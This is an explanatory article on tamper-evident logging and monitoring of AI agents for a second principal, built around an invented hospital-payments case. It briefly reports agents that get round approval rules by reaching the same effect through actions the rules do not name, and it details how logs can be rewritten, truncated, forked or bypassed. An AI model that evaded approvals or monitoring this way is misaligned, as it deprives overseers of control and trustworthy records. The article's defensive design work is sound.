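# Tamper-evident logs held for a second principal: what a monitor that can only record deters and enables

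## What is a log held for a second principal?

A tamper-evident log is a record of actions in which a check will reveal any later alteration. It matters most when one party runs an activity and another has a right to the record of what happened. This arrangement has become a practical question because of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as paying bills or editing files with little supervision. The company that runs an agent usually also writes the only account of what the agent did.

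A hospital, for example, hires a software vendor to pay its suppliers. The vendor runs an AI agent that reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money from the hospital's account. Both sides want a monitor, a second program that watches the agent, but they disagree about what it may do. The hospital wants it to stop any payment that looks wrong. The vendor objects that false alarms would delay payments to honest suppliers, that its own staff would have to handle the complaints, and that a customer who can halt payments would partly control the vendor's product. They agree only that the monitor may keep a record and that the hospital has a right to it.

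The case is invented, but the tension is common. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour, and whose interests may conflict. At present the hospital would probably have to take the vendor's word. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that commercial products for monitoring agents collect their traces from the agent's process or the operator's infrastructure, so an operator with a motive can rewrite them before the customer sees them. Figuera is an independent researcher promoting a competing design, but the observation does not depend on that design.

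A principal is a party that a monitor or agent acts for and answers to. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different owners, defines the word in much the same way. The vendor, which runs the recorded activity, is the first principal. The hospital is the second principal, though a regulator, an accident investigator or an outside auditor could fill that role instead. The recorded party is whoever's actions the log records, which here means the agent and, through it, the vendor.

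### Log, flag, block, escalate

A monitor can have four levels of authority. At the lowest, it only logs what the agent does, which adds knowledge after the fact. For example, when the agent pays an invoice, the monitor records the payee, the sum, the time and the matching order.

A monitor that flags also picks out an entry and sends somebody a notice, but the payment still goes through. The notice draws the hospital's attention to the entry and so shortens the detection delay, which is the time between an action and the moment someone able to respond learns of it from the record. Unlike logging, flagging requires somebody to decide what a suspicious payment looks like.

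A monitor with the power to block refuses the payment. Here the monitor controls the outcome for the first time, because a rule fixed in advance overrides the agent's choice. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper sceptical of monitoring, holds that a monitor able to block has become a "governance boundary" and is no longer a monitor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also separates monitoring from intervention within human oversight.

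To escalate is to suspend the payment and pass the decision to a higher authority. How much control the vendor loses depends on who decides. The vendor's own duty manager would cost it some time but no control, whereas the hospital's finance director could veto every payment that reaches her. The two sides must also agree on what happens when nobody answers. The protocol of Qian and colleagues freezes the disputed resources against further changes if a conflict is not resolved within its time limit. The trigger for escalation also needs to be defined carefully. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that get round an approval rule by achieving the same effect through an action the rule does not name. It proposes attaching approval to the capability, which for the hospital would mean any way of moving money, whatever the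 agent calls it.

Logging is the least of the four because it leaves every decision with the first principal. The agent makes the same payments at the same times as it would without the log. Quarrelling parties may also settle on logging because it requires less agreement. Qian and colleagues observe that a single principal can end any dispute by fiat, whereas independent principals need mutual agreement, a policy fixed beforehand or an arbiter. With a log, the hospital and the vendor have to agree only on what the monitor writes down, and can go on disagreeing about which payments are wrong. For work across organisations in which every change needs review before it takes effect, however, Qian and colleagues go further and recommend that nothing happen until a coordinator authorises it.

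### What the vendor gives up

The vendor still makes its own decisions, but it can no longer keep them secret or deny them. Without the log, only the vendor knows how often its agent pays an invoice twice. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes monitoring as a way to reduce this kind of information gap between a principal and those who act for it. The gap is worth money to the vendor when its contract with the hospital comes up for renewal. Being able to deny fault also helps the vendor when there is a complaint. If a supplier's money has gone to the wrong account, a vendor without a log can blame the supplier, the bank or the hospital's own ordering system, and the hospital will struggle to prove otherwise.

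Losing deniability matters most to a vendor with something to deny, and an honest vendor may welcome a record that clears it. But even an honest vendor has reason to mind the loss of secrecy, because it has methods it would rather not show to a customer who might take them to a competitor.

A designer can partly separate the vendor's secrecy from its deniability. In the scheme Figuera proposes, each entry holds the type of action, its result, the time, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and nobody can in practice rebuild the document from it. The hospital could use these entries to check whether an invoice in its own files is the one the agent handled, but it could not read an invoice it had never seen. The vendor would keep much of its secrecy and give up most of its deniability, and a second principal should probably ask for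 this trade first.

### Tampering, gaps, custody and access

Somebody with access to a tamper-evident record can alter it, but inspection will show the change, whereas nobody can alter a tamper-proof record. The usual technique is the hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes a log of this type for updates to a language model and reports that *undetected* modification is infeasible. The hospital's vendor could still wipe the whole disk, but under a sound scheme it could not remove one payment and pass off the rest as the full record.

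A log has integrity if its entries are unchanged since the monitor wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every action that should be in it. An empty log has perfect integrity even when actions are missing from it. Figuera distinguishes the two properties. In his scheme, the outside services that an agent calls, such as a bank, sign receipts of what they observed, and a public log makes tampering with those receipts evident. An agent that avoids the cooperating services produces no receipts, so the log can still be incomplete.

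*The Two Boundaries* argues against monitoring because of gaps like this. A monitor can observe only what the watched system exposes. Even if it covers 99 per cent of the paths by which an agent can act, it leaves a gap of 1 per cent for each action, and agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a task. If every payment had an independent 1 per cent chance of taking an unwatched path, the log would miss at least one of 100 payments about 63 per cent of the time. This assumption favours the monitor, because an agent that has found an unwatched path may use it every time it matters. But the argument is weaker against logging in particular than the paper suggests, because a monitor that can block payments has the same gaps and cannot stop a payment it does not observe.

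Custody means physically or legally holding the record. By default, the first principal has custody. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the major regulations and standards typically give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the AI system, which work from the operational data they have. Custody can also be split. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device for checking what a data centre computes. The verifier keeps timestamped hashes of all the traffic, and the operator must later show, when asked, that the work it declared matches them. If the invoices were handled this way, the hospital would hold the hashes and the vendor would hold the documents. If the vendor then lost the documents, the hospital would know only that something had happened on Tuesday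 at 14:02.

Holding a record is also different from having the right to read it. That right comes in three degrees.

| Access | When the hospital may read the log | When it learns that the agent paid an invoice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Only after an agreed trigger, such as a loss above a set sum | After the loss, if the loss is large enough to open the log |
| On request | Whenever it asks | The next time it asks and looks in the right place |
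| Live | As the agent acts | Within minutes, if somebody is watching |

Flight recorders are close to the sealed type, since investigators turn to them after an accident. Truck recorders are close to the on-request type, since an inspector can ask for the driver's hours at the roadside. The argument for live access comes from people who want closer supervision of AI developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that periodic inspections and standardised reports cannot keep up with complex, fast-moving and dangerous industries, and that regulators of those industries need extensive rights to information and must watch each firm continuously. Live access leaves the vendor with the least secrecy. It also blurs the line between recording an action and stopping it, because a hospital that sees a bad payment in time can ring its bank.

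### Four conditions

A log does something for the second principal only if all of the following hold:

1. Nobody can change the record unnoticed.
2. Nobody can withhold it.
3. Someone reads it.
4. That reader can act on it.

An action that never enters the log belongs under withholding, since the vendor has then kept it back from the start.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. An engineer at the vendor might alter an embarrassing sum after it is logged. The entries might be intact, but the vendor's lawyers refuse every request to see them, claiming confidentiality. The hospital might receive 40,000 entries a month and file them unread. Or a clerk might read them and find the double payment, but the contract gives the hospital no right to get a refund, demand an explanation or end the contract.

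Most technical writing deals with the first half of the list. Figuera sets five requirements for a record of an agent's action: the agent and its operator cannot forge it, the owner can verify it independently, outsiders cannot read it, it comes from a party that was present, and the owner can retrieve it later. A record could meet all five and still go unread for years. The five-plane architecture lists "audit opacity" as a threat, meaning that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did because the evidence is incomplete, untrustworthy or unavailable. However, the architecture places the company's own control layer inside the boundary of trust. That is reasonable for a company that wants to watch its agents, but the hospital cannot make the same assumption because the company is the party it wants to check.

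The literature on accountability is the better guide to reading a log and acting on it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A log gives the forum something to ask about but does not create the forum. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." Its governance layer therefore joins the record to a forum where somebody can review the act and seek repair.

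### Who is entitled to verify

Auditability is the third of ten principles in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, published as a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. It requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while the agent is working and afterwards, but does not specify who those parties are or who authorises them. Under its practical guidance, developers should build interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did for them, and deployers should configure tamper-evidence and protect the logs. The first principal therefore does this work, and the end user is the only outsider with a definite role. Oddly, the report expressly includes affected external parties under another principle, legibility, which concerns whether people can understand an agent's reasoning.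 On a literal reading, an outsider should be able to understand the agent's account of itself but has no stated right to check it.

Little has been written about monitors that answer to several principals, and much of the related work is about agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls the loyalty of an agent that represents one person against another an under-studied problem. Qian and colleagues give each principal its own agent, whereas the hospital and the vendor share one monitor. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) covers oversight, but only for a single principal. It suggests that the control machinery could be extended to several principals, but that the analysis of who is responsible would be hard to extend. The records also have no settled format, and *AI Identity* found no widely adopted standard for letting several parties verify an agent's history.

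Work on arms-control-style agreements about AI comes closest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival states that would not trust each other's staff to test a model might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI auditors are attractive partly because the parties can wipe their memory of confidential information afterwards, though it says it is unclear when such auditors will be capable and reliable enough. A log can use this solution only in part, because its purpose is to keep a record.

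People have done this job for decades. Inspectors general in the United States work inside federal agencies and report both to the agency head and to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) says puts them in a position to advise both. By statute (text on govinfo), an inspector general must send any document recommending corrective action to the agency head and the relevant congressional committees. Inspectors general report suspected federal crimes to the Attorney General, who can prosecute. They can recommend corrective action but cannot order it. Their reporting duties include a semiannual report and a "seven-day letter" for especially serious problems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The inspector general sends the letter to the agency head, who must forward it to Congress within seven days and may add comments but may not withhold it.

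## How is a record made so that changes to it show?

An inspector general can vouch for a report, but the hospital has only a file on the vendor's computers. It needs a way to tell whether anyone has edited that file since the monitor wrote it. The methods for this are old by the standards of computing. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes one of several new recorders for AI agents, traces them to a scheme by Haber and Stornetta for time-stamping documents and claims no new signing method.

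All of these methods rely on hashes, the fingerprints that Figuera's scheme uses. A hash function calculates a fingerprint from a document. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the document is a single payment or a year of invoices. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a fingerprint that looks unrelated. Some different documents must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible documents than fingerprints, but nobody can in practice find such a pair. A hospital that has written down the 32 bytes can therefore check years later whether a file is still the one it saw. But the calculation isn't secret, so the vendor can compute fingerprints just as easily.

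### Three payments in a chain

Suppose the agent makes three payments one morning, and the third pays the same laundry bill again by mistake. The monitor writes the hash chain below. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long for readability.

| Entry | Payment | Fingerprint of the entry before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, $1,200 to Alder Surgical | none |
| 2 | 09:20, $4,800 to Birch Linen | 7c1e |
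| 3 | 09:31, $4,800 to Birch Linen | 3fa9 |

An engineer at the vendor wants the two laundry payments to look different, so he changes the sum in entry 2 to $480. The hospital checks the log by recomputing each entry's fingerprint and comparing it with the one stored in the next entry. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, which matches. Entry 2 now gives e652, but entry 3 contains 3fa9, so the check fails there. The hospital cannot recover the old sum from 3fa9, but it can test a guess of $4,800 by putting that sum back into entry 2 and checking whether the fingerprint is 3fa9.

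If the engineer leaves entry 2 alone and changes the sum in entry 3, every check passes. Entry 3 has a new fingerprint, but there is no entry 4 to hold the old one. Every check would also pass if he deleted entry 3.

A more careful engineer can change entry 2 without being detected. He computes its new fingerprint, e652, and writes it into entry 3 in place of 3fa9. In a longer log he would have to repeat this for every later entry, which a computer can do very quickly. The chain is then consistent but describes a payment that never happened. A hash chain alone therefore protects a log only against someone who cannot rewrite every entry after the one he changes. To stop the careful engineer, either the rewriting must require a secret he does not have, or somebody outside the vendor must hold the fingerprint of a later entry, such as the original entry 3.

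### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used a secret. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), followed a year later. They rely on the message authentication code (MAC), which is a fingerprint computed from a document and a secret key together. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code for a changed document. A single fixed key would not be enough, because an intruder who took over the logging machine would find it there and could recompute every code. In their scheme the machine therefore changes its key after each entry. Leaving out some details, the steps are:

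1. Before logging starts, the machine and a trusted outside computer share a first key, A₁. In the running example, the outside computer belongs to the hospital.
2. When entry *j* arrives, the machine extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entry *j*).
3. It computes the code Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 3 and finds A₄. To change entry 2, he needs a correct code under A₂, but to get A₂ from A₄ he would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody can do in practice. The hospital can start from A₁, hash forward to A₂ and A₃, and recompute each code.

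A log has forward integrity if an attacker who obtains the current key still cannot alter entries written before then without detection. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property.

Ma and Tsudik also found that entries could still be deleted from the end of the log. The intruder can delete entries 2 and 3, and the hospital will not notice unless it knows how many entries there should be. He cannot then continue the log, because he has A₄ and the next entry would need A₂. The hospital would therefore see no new entries, which is suspicious if the agent pays bills all day but not if it runs once a week. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing entry when it finishes a log, so only a log that is still open can be shortened unnoticed.

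Checking only the last code is also unsafe. Schneier and Kelsey reason that a correct code on the last chain value covers all the earlier entries too, so a reader can have the trusted computer verify just that one. Ma and Tsudik show how an intruder can exploit this. He rewrites entry 2, rebuilds the chain values, and leaves the old codes on entries 2 and 3, although they are now wrong. Then he lets the machine log entries 4 and 5, whose codes he can compute correctly from A₄. The last code is then correct despite the change, so the hospital should always check every code, which would reveal the wrong one at entry 2.

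Ma and Tsudik's own design combines each new code with the earlier ones into a single running tag and erases the separate codes. An intruder who cuts off the end of the log cannot work out what the tag was at that point. However, with a single tag, one changed entry makes the whole batch fail verification without showing which entry it was, as Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their system, Nitro, also keeps a running tag but saves encrypted copies of it at intervals, so that an auditor can narrow down where the change is. In their tests under heavy load, Nitro lost almost no entries, while other systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent.

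For a second principal, all of these schemes have a more basic weakness, because they assume the logging machine is honest until someone takes it over. The vendor runs the machine from the first day and can copy A₁ before the machine erases it. With that copy, the vendor can compute every later key and rewrite the log from the start. Schneier and Kelsey do list a computer whose controller wants to "rewrite history" among the uses of their scheme. But then the keys have to be out of the controller's reach, for instance inside tamper-resistant hardware that somebody else inspects.

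The hospital's copy of A₁ is also a problem, because the same key both makes and checks a code. The hospital could write a false entry with a valid code, and a court could not tell which side had written it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from checking it. The vendor signs entries with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key without being able to make new ones. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, note that some records, such as company accounts that present and future shareholders may want to verify, need this kind of public checking. Signatures take much more computing than shared keys, but in their scheme a checker performs only a small, fixed number of the computation-heavy operations, however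 long the log is.

A good method can still be implemented badly. Dörre and Ottenhues (2023), in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, studied the log sealing in journald, a Linux logging service, and presented it as an example of the problems that arise when cryptography is used in a complex real system.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. They write that the problem does not arise when a machine always has a reliable connection, because it can send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. The vendor and the hospital have such a connection. The vendor may not want to send the entries themselves, but it can send their fingerprints, which its engineer cannot alter once they are in the hospital's files.

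### Finding one payment among a million

If the hospital keeps only the latest fingerprint of a long chain, checking one old payment is slow, because the hospital must follow every link from that payment to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solve this with a tree. They also assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the beginning, which fits the hospital's position better than assuming an honest start. They do require whoever submits an event to behave correctly while submitting it. Here the monitor submits the events, so the vendor must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

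They build on a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. Suppose the log holds four payments. The vendor computes a fingerprint for each, combines the first two fingerprints into one and the last two into another, then combines those two into a single fingerprint called the root. The root changes if anyone changes any of the four payments, so the hospital needs to keep only the root.

To prove that payment 2 is in the log, the vendor gives the hospital an inclusion proof, which consists of the fingerprint of payment 1 and the joint fingerprint of payments 3 and 4, along with payment 2. The hospital computes the fingerprint of payment 2, combines it with that of payment 1, combines the result with the joint fingerprint, and compares the outcome with the root in its files. A vendor that had altered payment 2 would have to find other fingerprints that led to the same root, which nobody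 can do in practice.

A proof for a log of four payments needs two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a hash chain of that length, the hospital would have to follow about half a million links on average, or nearly 17 megabytes of fingerprints. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a chain might need 800 megabytes. Adding an entry to a chain takes less work than adding one to a tree, but they argue that the chain loses this advantage as soon as anyone audits it.

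The hospital also needs to know that the vendor has only added to the log. Suppose it holds Monday's root, which covers three payments, and receives Friday's, which covers seven. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the vendor must send five fingerprints: a joint one for payments 1 and 2, single ones for payments 3 and 4, a joint one for payments 5 and 6, and a single one for payment 7. The hospital can rebuild Monday's root from the first two, leaving the other places in the tree blank, and Friday's root from all five. If both match the roots it received, the hospital can tell, without reading any of the payments, that Friday's log begins with the same three payments as Monday's.

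The tree can also let the hospital check that search results are complete. If each payment carries its amount, each joint fingerprint can carry the largest amount beneath it, and the hashing covers these amounts too. When the hospital asks for every payment above $10,000, the vendor may skip any branch whose largest amount is $10,000 or less, and the hospital can check that it has skipped nothing else. Without these amounts, the vendor could return nine genuine payments and omit a tenth without the hospital noticing.

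None of this works unless somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach hold that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a given root, because the operator can then change whatever lies beneath it. The hospital does not have to check every root, however. If each root has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked and the vendor has tampered with 50 of them, the hospital has about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. The vendor must not be able to predict which roots the hospital will check.

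### Two versions of one log

Equivocation is cheating by showing different versions of a log to different parties. For example, the vendor gives the hospital a log in which the agent paid Birch Linen once. It gives its own insurer a log in which the agent paid twice, and claims for the loss. Equivocation is also known as a fork because the two logs share their early entries and then diverge. Checking either log alone won't reveal the cheating, since each has a correct chain, a correct tree and the vendor's genuine signature.

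The hospital and the insurer can expose the vendor only by comparing roots. If the vendor has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it cheated. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass the roots they receive to one another, or that the party keeping the log publish each root where everybody will see the same one. For a related time-stamping service, they suggest publishing in a newspaper.

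Publishing a root, or lodging it with an outsider, is called anchoring. With an anchor, the hospital and the insurer do not have to know about each other. Each compares its own log with the anchored root, and if the logs differ, at least one finds a mismatch. A fingerprint is short enough to send over almost any channel. Schneier and Kelsey calculated that people could confirm the opening of a log by reading about 22 digits over the telephone. They also proposed that machines enter each other's latest chain values in their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite several.

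The outsider has to be independent of the vendor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may show tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several places to put the fingerprint. One is a timestamping authority, which signs it with the date. Another is a transparency log, a public append-only list like those that record website certificates. Both require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A third is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. With this option the parties do not have to agree on a keeper, but they depend on the chain staying available and keeping its past entries unchanged.

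The Agent Flight Recorder uses a blockchain but acknowledges that the other options may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The hospital and the vendor could write such an agreement into their contract. A signed root that the vendor emails to the hospital every evening would probably be enough for most disputes between them. It would not help the insurer, which would first have to find out that the hospital had a copy.

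### The Agent Flight Recorder

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python code that intercept an agent's calls to its tools and write an entry for each. An entry has eight fields:

- the action the agent proposed
- the rules that a guardrail applied to it, and the result
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources and outputs the agent had drawn on
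- the versions of the software
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The hospital could look up whether a person had approved the second payment to Birch Linen and which invoice the agent had been reading. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the last. They started with a plain text log and added the eight fields, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries, and finally anchoring. The value anchored for batch *t* is Rₜ = hash(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of that batch's Merkle tree. Because each value includes the one before, deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

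They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries in four ways, at ten positions each. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the other two were its last two entries. The table shows the share of attempts that their verification program detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Eight fields | Hash chain | Merkle batches | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
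| Deleting an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. For the forks, the researchers recorded a second branch and compared its batch values with those they had anchored for the original. All ten forks produced a mismatch. Without the anchored values, both branches passed every check.

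The 90 per cent figure means that changes were detected at nine of the ten positions tested. The exception was the last entry in the log, which has no later entry to hold its fingerprint. An intruder who picked an entry at random would escape detection about once in 10,000 attempts, but one who understood hash chains would pick the last entry and escape every time. Merkle batching detected changes to the last entry partly because 10,000 entries make exactly 100 full batches, so that entry was already in a finished batch. In a log that is still running, up to 99 recent entries are waiting for their batch to close.

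The edits were also crude, because they left the later links in the chain unrepaired. Someone in control of the machine could rebuild the chain and the batch roots, and no check would fail unless a copy of an earlier value was kept elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their detection rates hold only when the evidence they assume is available, such as anchored roots or a copy of the log on another machine. The results without anchoring are therefore of little use to a second principal, since the party it distrusts controls the machine.

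The full system adds little overhead. It took about 48 microseconds to write a typical entry, compared with about 20 for the plain log. Roughly one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the machine was closing a batch and signing its anchor. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log.

Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees, which may change a good deal.

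Batch size also determines how long the vendor can rewrite an entry, because it can change anything it has not yet anchored. At one entry a second, a batch of 100 closes in 100 seconds. With batches of ten, the wait drops to ten seconds and the projected cost rises to $22.95. But an agent that writes 40,000 entries a month for the hospital would fill a batch of 100 only about every 108 minutes. It would be better to anchor such a slow log at fixed intervals, and hourly anchoring would cost less than $2 a month at the same fees. The hospital would have to check that the anchors arrive on time, since the vendor could delay one while it decided what the log should contain.

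The eight fields made entries easier to find. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for a particular guardrail decision returned 79 matches, only one of which was right, while a search by field returned just the right one. This is useful to a hospital clerk with thousands of entries to read, but the comparison favors the new system. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the questions themselves, and they acknowledge that a plain text log is not a mature audit system.

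Most of the evaluation used artificial activity from a workload generator. The only real data were 38 events from five runs of a software-engineering agent, which the researchers used to check timing and storage. The tampering test was a single run. The researchers did not build a version with signed files or a timestamping authority for comparison, so the case for a blockchain over those alternatives is an untested argument. The tests show that established techniques work together as expected and add little delay. They are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, and they do not cover actions that bypass the recorder and so leave no entry.

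### Entries written after a takeover

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described in 1998. An attacker who controls the recording machine can make it write anything, and no chain, key or anchor can ensure that new entries are true. Schneier and Kelsey describe an intruder who breaks in without leaving a trace and logs a fake attack hours later, so that investigators get the time of the break-in wrong. The hospital can rely on entries the machine wrote and anchored before the takeover, but it may not know exactly when the takeover happened.

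If the attacker is an outsider, the hospital can still trust the log up to that point. The vendor is a harder case because it has controlled the machine since the first entry, so there may never have been a period when the log was reliable. If the vendor makes the monitor write $480 when the agent pays $4,800, that entry will pass every check described here, though the hospital's bank statement will still show $4,800. Anchoring does force the vendor to settle on the false figure before the next root goes out, when it does not yet know which payments the hospital will question.

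## Can a record be made impossible to withhold without becoming a veto?

A bank statement can expose a missing log entry as well as a false one. If the hospital's statement lists 212 payments for the month and the log lists 211, the vendor has to explain the difference. But many things an agent does leave no trace with a bank or any other outsider. It may read a patient's file, or change the account number stored for a supplier and change it back a week later. For such actions the hospital depends on the log alone, and a hash chain cannot force the vendor to record them. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their recorder captures every action.

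The vendor can withhold a record at three points. It can keep an action out of the log, destroy or hold back an entry after the monitor has written it, or maintain a complete log and refuse to hand it over.

### Keeping an action out of the log

The best defence is to put the recorder where every action must pass. For example, the hospital's bank could accept a payment order only if it is signed with a key that only the recorder has. The agent then cannot pay anyone without going through the recorder, which writes the entry before it signs the order. If the recorder only observes the agent's traffic, the vendor can bypass it by sending a payment by another route.

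Proposed standards for agent records tend not to specify how operators capture their agents' actions. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a common format in which an agent's operator signs records of the agent's actions and sends them to an independent custodian. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and will expire on 15 October 2026 unless renewed. It requires exactly one record for every "material action", which includes any transfer of money, change to a contract or access to regulated data, and anything an outside system cannot easily undo. It does not specify the method of capture, so a checkpoint that the agent can bypass conforms to the draft as well as one it cannot bypass.

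The hospital also needs to know that the recorder on the vendor's premises is the program the two sides agreed on, which hardware attestation can show. A chip in the machine takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. The hospital checks the signed fingerprint against that of the agreed program to see if the vendor has swapped in a version that skips entries.

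Morrow points out in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* that current attestation methods establish that a system is trustworthy at one moment, but do not address whether it performed a claimed action. The vendor could keep the attested recorder running while a second copy of the agent, on another machine with its own password, edits the supplier list, and the hospital would still receive valid attestations. Attestation therefore helps only if the recorder also controls something the agent needs, such as the key for payments, and then only for actions that need it. The hospital would want the same arrangement for the supplier list, since changing an account number there redirects payments.

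### Destroying or delaying an entry

The recorder should send the hospital a copy of each entry as soon as it is written, because the vendor cannot destroy a copy the hospital already has. If the vendor objects to showing the hospital every entry, the recorder can encrypt the copies and an outsider can keep the key. Sending only fingerprints of the entries would not be enough, since the vendor could still lose the entries.

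The hospital must also notice when a copy fails to arrive. Sequence numbers are enough to reveal a gap in the middle of the log. If entries 4,101, 4,102 and 4,104 arrive, the hospital can tell that 4,103 is missing. In Emirdag's scheme, a record fails verification unless its number is exactly one higher than the previous record's. But sequence numbers don't help at the end of the log, where the hospital can't tell whether the agent is idle or the vendor is holding entries back.

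A regular "still recording" signal can distinguish the two. For example, the recorder sends a signed message every ten minutes with the time and the number of the latest entry, even if the agent has done nothing. If two signals in a row fail to arrive, the hospital can telephone the vendor the same afternoon, knowing when the silence began but not what happened during it.

Truck recorders already check themselves for faults in a similar way. Most long-distance trucks in the United States carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records the driver's hours. According to FMCSA's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), guidance from the federal truck safety regulator, the device must detect its own malfunctions and missing data. It flags more than 30 minutes of driving by unidentified drivers in 24 hours. It also registers a malfunction if it loses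 power for 30 minutes or more of driving in that period. Shorter losses of power count only as a "data diagnostic event", which the driver can typically resolve by following instructions.

The European equivalent is the tachograph. The European Union's tachograph regulation (2024) requires older, electronic analogue models to mark every opening of the case that holds the record sheet and any power cut longer than a tenth of a second, at the latest when the power returns. Such marks are possible because the recorder can be checked against the truck's physical movement, since somebody must have been driving if the wheels turned. An agent has no physical movement to check, but the bill from its language model provider would serve a similar purpose because it shows how often the agent used the model.

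An outside count like this is valuable because sequence numbers and signals both start too late to catch an action that the vendor drops before recording it. Emirdag holds that a gap in the numbers, or an odd timestamp, is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the capture software. That is true once a record has its number, but under either arrangement the draft allows, an action can be dropped before then without leaving a gap. If the operator's software assigns the numbers, it can skip an action and give its number to the next one. If the custodian assigns them, it can number only what reaches it. A rival draft, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), uses the heading "Absence is not a negative claim" for a section, and the phrase applies here.

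The delay between capturing an action and submitting the record needs a limit, which Emirdag sets at 300 seconds. Without one, the vendor could hold each entry until it knew whether anyone had complained about the payment. Five minutes is probably too short for a supplier to complain, but it is plenty of time for software to detect that it has paid a bill twice.

### Refusing to hand over the log

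If the hospital has readable copies, it can consult the record even when the vendor refuses to hand it over. Often, though, the first principal will accept an outside copy only if a neutral party holds it. Emirdag's custodian is such a party and must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Auditors, regulators and insurers can then verify a record without the operator's cooperation.

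Reading it is harder because the records keep the agent's inputs and outputs as hashes, with optional summaries, and a payment record must have at least one field that the operator has redacted and replaced with a hash of the original. The hospital might verify that the record of the second payment to Birch Linen was intact and still have to ask the vendor what the invoice said. The draft also concedes that an operator and custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress evidence. Emirdag has a commercial interest in outside custody. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026), a companion document, states that the infrastructure for it remains the property of Emirdag's company, VERIDIC.

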